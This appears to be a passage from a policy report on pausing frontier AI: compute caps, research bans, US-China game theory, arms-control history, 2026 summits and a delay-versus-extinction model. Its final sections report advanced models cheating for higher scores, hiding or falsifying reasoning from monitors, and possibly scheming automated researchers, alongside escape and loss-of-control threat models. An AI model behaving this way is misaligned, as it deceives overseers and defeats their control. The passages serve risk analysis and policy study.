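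Small clusters may benefit less than this suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly under twofold a year. However, Patel and Han's runs were 100,000 times smaller than the cap, and they had no access to companies' secret methods.

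#### The acceleration of 2026

Progress may have become much faster recently. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

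A language model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among some number of equally likely options. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, that number used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

A cap would not necessarily become ineffective seven times as fast now, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better methods, and a cap would prevent them from using more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, suggests an ordinary explanation for the jump: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had available. This is plausible, and such a backlog can be used up only once. But if better methods account for most of the jump, the older estimates of three-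 or fourfold improvement a year are too low and the cap would fail sooner. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how much compute it used for each model.

#### Limiting loss instead of compute

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which released the figures, proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. They might agree not to train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would not weaken as training methods improved, because it applies to the model's loss rather than to the compute used to train it.

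Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures. But he notes that pretraining loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. MIRI's cap avoids this problem because it counts every stage of training.

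Developers could also cheat on a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

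Loss is probably more useful for deciding when to lower a compute cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which experts would lower the cap whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, but they would need access to the model, or honest reports from its developer, to know its loss.

### How governments could lose the option

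Governments that are not ready for a cap might want to keep the option of imposing one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways they could lose that option and judges how easily each could be undone. Four are reversible. For example, a country that refuses inspectors might later admit them, and AI companies could lose their political influence. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them and a society's growing dependence on AI.

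He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse. Two involve the discovery of an efficient method, through either steady progress or an entirely new approach to AI, and nobody can make researchers forget it. In the other three, a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one to the public, or lets loose one that can copy itself and survive without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on desperate responses to the last case, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but even these might fail.

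Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a harmful successor. MIRI's draft is most outdated on this point. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors needed to look only for new training. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. An agreement signed now would therefore probably have to monitor how finished models are used, which is much harder than monitoring training.

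Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. By itself, that argument would justify almost any restriction at almost any time, but it works well for precautions that impose little burden. Barnett wants governments to find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. He would also keep chip factories in few countries and make developers report what their models can do. None of these measures stops anyone's research, and governments would find most of them useful even if they never imposed a cap.

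### Banning the research itself

A cap that has to last for decades needs limits on research into better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself made training 7.2 times as efficient. Another invention like that could shorten the time a cap works by about two years, with little warning.

Their draft would restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, distributed training, better AI chips and new ways to make them. Officials would either monitor or prohibit each line of research. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted unless it also made AI more capable in general.

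#### People

Monitors would start with the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, and cite an Amazon laboratory head who would have trusted fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

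Monitoring a few thousand people is practical, but a new idea could come from any of the about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences or the eight million who used Hugging Face in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

#### Publications

Publications are easy to monitor because researchers want them to be read. A ban on publishing would slow the spread of ideas, and researchers would probably make less progress if they could not build on one another's work. But inspectors would lose their best public evidence of what researchers had discovered. A famous scientist who stopped publishing would also no longer attract attention, because everyone else in the field would have stopped too.

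#### Experiments

Researchers need many chips to test some of their ideas. If Davidson is right that the benefits of many methods appear mainly in large runs, a compute cap would itself slow the research, because nobody could lawfully do the most informative experiments. Inspectors might also notice a forbidden method in the code for a monitored run.

Checks would miss small experiments. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10^19 operations, which the 16 unregistered chips in the worked example could perform in under eleven minutes. The study also found that better data helped more than better models. To stop gains from better data, officials would have to restrict how people collect and filter text, which looks much like what search engines and libraries ordinarily do.

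#### The cost to free inquiry

Under the draft, states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A professor could break the law by explaining a training method to students. Researchers would often have to ask officials whether a question was permitted before they knew where it would lead. If waiting seemed dangerous, the head of the new office could immediately change which research was prohibited, for up to 30 days.

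The precedents for limiting research are not very reassuring. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The government also controlled encryption as a weapon until 1996. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1975, at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed not to attempt certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists shared a worry about what they might release, while AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their work is.

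Paying researchers to do other work may do more to limit AI research than punishing them. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar programme for a few thousand AI researchers would be expensive at their current salaries, but it would cost much less than the data centres they use, and it would not make having an idea a crime.

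Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. Such restrictions would probably slow open research substantially. They would do much less to convince China that a few dozen Americans in a classified laboratory had stopped work, or to convince the United States that a similar group in China had stopped.

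## Whether rival states would keep to a limit

With perfect inspections, each government could find out whether its rival was cheating, but the agreement would last only if both preferred keeping it to winning the race. Opponents of restriction such as McGinnis doubt that they would.

### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between pausing frontier AI and racing ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, attaches illustrative numbers to a choice like this. Each country values its survival at 1 and sole control of the most powerful AI at 4. If both pause or both race, they share control equally. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys all of this is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country's payoffs are then:

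- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- it races alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- its rival races alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

*The American payoff comes first in each pair.*

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whether China pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or races (1.0 instead of 0.6). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

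Fear of a shared disaster can give rival countries a reason to keep to a pause. Suppose one country racing alone creates the same 40% risk of catastrophe as two racing. Racing alone is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so neither country gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, this holds whenever the risk from a lone racer exceeds 34%.

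Mutual racing is also still stable, because a country that pauses while its rival races gets only 0.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Here, a government should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause as well. Inspections help by giving it that confidence. If racing carried a risk above 70% no matter who did it, a government would do better to pause even while its rival raced, because half the control of a world that probably won't survive isn't worth the cost of racing.

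Both governments have to be afraid for this to work. A government that puts the risk from one state racing alone at only 20% will race, and a more frightened rival that knows this will race too. So disagreement about how hard alignment is makes an agreement harder to reach, and published evidence of accidents might help more than another round of promises.

Reducing the value of victory would also help. If sole control were worth 2 instead of 4, a country would gain no more from racing alone than from a mutual pause, even at Gan's original risks. The two countries could try to reduce that value by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI, although nobody could easily hold the winner to such a promise.

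### How long a pause could last

Gan then asks how long an agreement would hold if one country could resume work in secret. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both begin a planned 36-month pause in making AI more capable but continue their safety research.

A six-month lead gives the leader more than six months of safety, because the follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to copy. If copying initially brings *u* times as much progress as the follower's own research, catching a leader that has stopped takes about

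(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

times as long as the original lead. When *u* is 4, this is about twice as long. In Gan's main example, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and catching up takes 12 months. A country six to nine months ahead, as Sacks thinks America is, might therefore be able to pause alone for somewhat longer than its lead.

The time a secret project needs to reach the leader's frozen position shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts two years into the pause has far more of it than one that starts on the first day.

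#### The price of deterrence

Monitoring is supposed to catch the cheat before that happens. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a secret project, and *w* the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If this happens, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0, the payoff from a race. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

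(1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, which means a 32% chance of catching the cheat. That is enough to deter cheating because a country loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it and gains only 0.7 if they don't. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so this offers little protection against leaders who miscalculate or enjoy gambling.

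Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month costs each country 27*m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will monitor at a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The time to respond therefore has to be at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27), or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
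| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

Gan finds that after month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Gan also shows how this date changes under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
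| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |
| The leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |

If the cost were halved, the states would keep cooperating for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a secret project could catch up.

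These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs without evidence and assumed the cost of monitoring. The underlying scenario, which draws on work by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also has a much higher risk of catastrophe from a race, 80%. At that risk, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart in response to cheating, so the threat to restart would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

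Some of the model's assumptions look too pessimistic. In the model, a cheating country can run its normal research programme in secret, whereas real inspectors would probably limit it to the chips it had managed to hide. The countries also keep adding chips throughout the pause. If they agreed to stop, or let inspectors control where new chips went, the time to respond would shrink much more slowly. The assumption that all findings are true and public looks too optimistic, because real governments would argue about ambiguous evidence while the time to respond ran out.

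The result is most useful as a warning against fixed terms. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, and MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. Inspections that were good enough at the start of either might not be three years later.

#### Limits in one country

Gan also uses the model to test limits that only the leader adopts while the follower races. A 12-month pause with extra safety research cuts the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the worldwide risk to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader most when its AI is most capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up. So a badly designed American law could be worse than none if China raced.

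The good result for the pause depends on the danger ending everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI protects the world. If the follower still has to go through the same dangerous stage, the risk is 94% even with the pause. That is a strong reason to prefer limits that both countries keep.

### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that both countries want to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They point out that its AI programme lacks the secrecy and tight controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese officials do not publicly talk about beating the United States to superintelligence. Americans do talk publicly about beating China, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues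 quote, concludes that US-associated actors have created almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Technology companies have an interest in spreading this story because fear of China helps them argue against regulation.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, however, and a government that wanted to overtake the United States would have good reason to say little. A government that is not racing now could also start later. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race will persuade China to join one, just as cooperation in a stag hunt fails when one player expects the other to defect. The United States would then risk losing the race, provoking a war that might become nuclear, and losing control of whatever it built.

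Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use some of it to work on alignment, and negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use its lead to work on alignment.

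One proposal is to start with safety research, because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one country finds a good way to align AI and publishes it, others will probably adopt it without a treaty. This seems right for methods that only make AI safer. But a more obedient AI is more useful, so governments may be reluctant to give away some of the best methods.

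### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes that states restrain one another without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state might begin by spying on the rival, then secretly spoil its training runs, then hack its power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it more or less exists already among the great powers.

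A passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues explains why fear alone might not be enough to make rival states keep to a limit. It compares attitudes to AI with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

Even unreliable sabotage could deter a race. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of turning a lone breakout back into an even race would remove the temptation to break out. Making the threat believable is harder. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Rendall and colleagues share some of their doubts. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss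 superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Rendall and colleagues think a government might still take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is easy to recognise. When Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research passed 20% in 2026, nobody treated that as a limit. A state might also start a war because it misread an ordinary training run as a bid for dominance.

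A treaty could set the missing threshold for when sabotage is allowed, so both sides would know what the threat covered. MIRI's draft, for example, allows sabotage as a last resort against training above its cap. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a penalty within an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### The record of arms control

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to large reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

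The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs destroyed first and inspections later. The Americans asked it to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own research while they kept their weapons and knowledge. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The country with a lead in AI would also be tempted to demand inspections before giving anything up. But China already has capable AI companies, so the United States has no monopoly and the two countries could pause on the same day. That makes the bargain fairer than Baruch's, but Gan's results suggest it is also harder to keep, because close rivals have less time to respond to cheating.

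#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, though they promised to work towards disarmament. Other members gave up nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and kept the right to nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

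American and Soviet alliances also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, by protecting many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. The treaty has had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left and then tested a weapon in 2006, and Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites.

Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI requires scarce equipment and large facilities. It also has peaceful uses, and access to them can be offered to countries as a reward for joining an agreement. But a finished model can be copied, unlike a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also places few limits on the strongest states, whereas an AI agreement would have to stop the United States and China themselves from exceeding the limit.

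#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 convention bans biological weapons outright but has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

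An AI project of that size would now need large data centres, which are easier to find than fermenters. But tens of thousands of people kept the earlier project secret for about 15 years. Research into better training methods is much more like biology than uranium enrichment, because small teams can do it in ordinary buildings and nearly all of it has an innocent explanation.

| Agreement | Result | What AI shares with it | Main difference |
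|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never adopted | Neither side wants to give up its advantage first | Both countries already have capable AI |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than Kennedy feared | Scarce equipment, large sites, peaceful uses | An AI limit would bind the leaders too |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Large-scale Soviet cheating | Research that is easy to hide or explain away | Frontier training needs large data centres |

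Gan notes that American officials who assessed the START nuclear treaty in 1989 separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for none of these. An AI agreement could probably provide for collecting information about large training runs. Judging violations would be harder, because governments disagree about how much computing power is dangerous.

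### What governments did in 2026

Heads of AI companies pleaded for action at a UN Security Council session on 23 September, and the United States refused. Trump had told the United Nations that week that he objected to global control of AI, but American officials were already talking to China.

#### The summits

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though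 analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). An incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test, because it is hard to imagine an American company wanting Beijing to hear about it first, or the US government wanting to admit that an American laboratory had lost control of hundreds of agents.

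Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen talks would cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful even if the countries never agreed on a limit. If they did agree on one, they would need to measure danger the same way to judge violations.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement addresses the danger of an accidental war, but it does nothing to slow AI development, and neither country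 could easily verify the other's compliance.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks due in November. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting mentions one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

#### China's position

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). His concern is close to the one behind most proposals for a limit. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

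China also wants the United Nations to lead. Asked in September whether dialogue with the United States was enough for governing AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a "fair and equitable" system with the UN as its main channel. He added that China would keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). "Fair" probably means, among other things, that richer countries should not use safety as a reason to deny others the technology.

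None of these statements commits China to a compute cap, a pause or foreign inspectors in its data centres. They show that China would be willing to discuss control of AI, which is more than Trump offered in public. No one will know whether China would accept the drawbacks of such measures until the United States makes a serious offer.

#### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. The best chip that Chinese companies can now buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent called it second-tier and said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

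Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the main disputes that the friendly meeting left unresolved.

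Export controls can make a pause safer for the leader. In Gan's example, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader's ideas lengthens that time to 14.9 months, so protecting secrets may help at least as much as restricting chips.

But controls can make an agreement less attractive to China. A follower that expects to do badly in an open race gains less from keeping a pause and more from a secret success. This is why cooperation ends so early in Gan's example when the leader expects 60% of control. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to trace than chips from Taiwan. The United States might get more from the controls by offering to relax them in return for inspections. Bessent instead described America's technological lead as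 the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

#### Other countries

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but at its recent pace AI could change a lot in that time.

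### Whether two countries could bind the rest

Nearly all the companies near the frontier are in the United States and China, so a limit that both countries kept would at first cover most of the danger. Gan points out that cooperation is also easier when there are few parties and they share a large stake. But other countries could try to take the lead while the two paused. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

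Most of those projects were probably nowhere near succeeding. But the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If 20 groups were each able to build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Very few groups could try to exceed a limit today, because most can't get the chips. If a country refused to join, the United States could cut off its supply with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and other allies that make chips or the machines used to make them. China could refuse to sell it Chinese chips. Together, they would leave the country with only the chips it already had and whatever it could smuggle in. Including Taiwan would be difficult, because China claims the island and might object to treating its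 government as a partner.

Rival superpowers have cooperated to limit a dangerous technology before. In 1967, at the height of the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States later pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work towards nuclear weapons. But neither superpower managed to stop India, Pakistan or Israel from acquiring them. The world has lived with those exceptions, partly because other states can deter a country with a few bombs, but it might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

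An AI agreement like MIRI's draft would have one advantage over the nuclear treaty in winning support, because it would bar every country, including the United States and China, from training AI above the same limit. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five recognised powers keep theirs. The countries that signed the Paris Call already seem to want rules. Russia would be harder to persuade, and threatening it with force would be as dangerous as threatening China, but it has few advanced chips of its own.

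The United States and China could probably use their control of chips to impose a limit on everyone else for a few years. That control would give them less leverage as training became more efficient, because a country that needed only a few dozen chips to train a dangerous model might already own them. The two powers would then need most other governments to enforce the limit willingly, within their borders and against their own researchers.

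## Whether delay would lower the risk of extinction

A limit on AI research that every country obeyed would postpone superintelligence, but people would still have to decide eventually whether to build it. The delay would lower the risk of extinction only if people used the time to learn how to build it safely and did not go extinct from another cause first.

### A model of delay

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence causes human extinction if people build it after a delay of *t* years. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from everything else, such as an engineered plague. Humanity's chance of surviving both is

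e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting helps as long as *p* is falling by more than *h*(1 − *p*) a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk *p* starts at 20% and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *k*, so that *p*(*t*) = 0.2e^(−*kt*). Suppose also that *h* is 0.002, or one chance in 500 each year. Waiting stops helping once *p* falls to *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*). If *k* is 0.1, research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and *p* reaches that point, about 2%, after 23 years. Waiting until then raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 94%. If *k* is 0.005, the stopping point is 29%, which is above the starting risk, so no delay helps.

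| *k* | Best delay | Survival with the best delay | Survival with a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| 0.01 | 18 years | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| 0.02 | 39 years | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 0.1 | 23 years | 93.6% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 98.1% | 97.4% |

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the same two dangers against each other and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent, such as the 2% at the stopping point, could be a rational gamble for humanity. Anyone who waited until superintelligence was perfectly safe would eventually lose more to other dangers than they gained from the delay.

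The early years of a delay add the most to the chance of survival, which helps because a compute cap may last only a few years. When *k* is 0.1, waiting ten years raises that chance to 91%, most of the way to the maximum.

Most of the disagreement about delay is over the value of *k*, which nobody has measured. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if research removes more than 0.8% of the remaining risk each year (*k* > 0.008).

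### The starting risk

In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked one group of AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

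The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Apparently, changing the wording alone can double the estimate. Neither question separates extinction from disempowerment, and only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. The survey is also three years old and did not ask how much the risk would fall if developers waited.

The AI Futures Project is far more pessimistic. In its worked example, which Gan borrows, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate the danger from each company and the government caps it. Catastrophe here includes loss of control, which might not kill everyone.

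These differences affect how much progress safety research must make to justify delay. With *h* still at 0.002, someone who puts the starting risk at 5% should favour delay only if *k* is above 0.038. For someone who puts the risk at 75%, almost any progress would justify waiting.

### How fast safety research is moving

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattering the user, and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less capable.

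The agents succeeded on all ten. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that 28 experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. On deception, the researchers closed 20% of the gap in safety, while the agents closed 85%. Eight hours is a short time for a person to do research, so the comparison probably favors the agents. But 800 hours of agents' work cost only about $18,000 in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

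A failure that researchers can already measure is the easiest kind to fix, because an agent can try hundreds of methods and keep whichever scores best. If all of alignment were like this, *k* would be high. But the failure people fear most is a superintelligence that passes every test and turns on them later. Nobody has a score for that, so researchers have to judge which ideas are promising without one.

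If only people can do this judging, they will be the bottleneck however many proposals AI produces. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests easing this bottleneck by having automated researchers start with experiments and use them to test and improve how people evaluate less measurable work. The essay also considers the harder case, in which the automated researchers are scheming against the people they work for.

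For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced ones. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Reinforcement learning has made the models better at cheating to get a higher score. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it.

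These sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models they describe, but the sources know more about those models than almost anyone else. Their doubts are mainly evidence that safety research is falling behind while models improve quickly, and weaker evidence that the research would fail during a halt, when researchers could study the same models for years.

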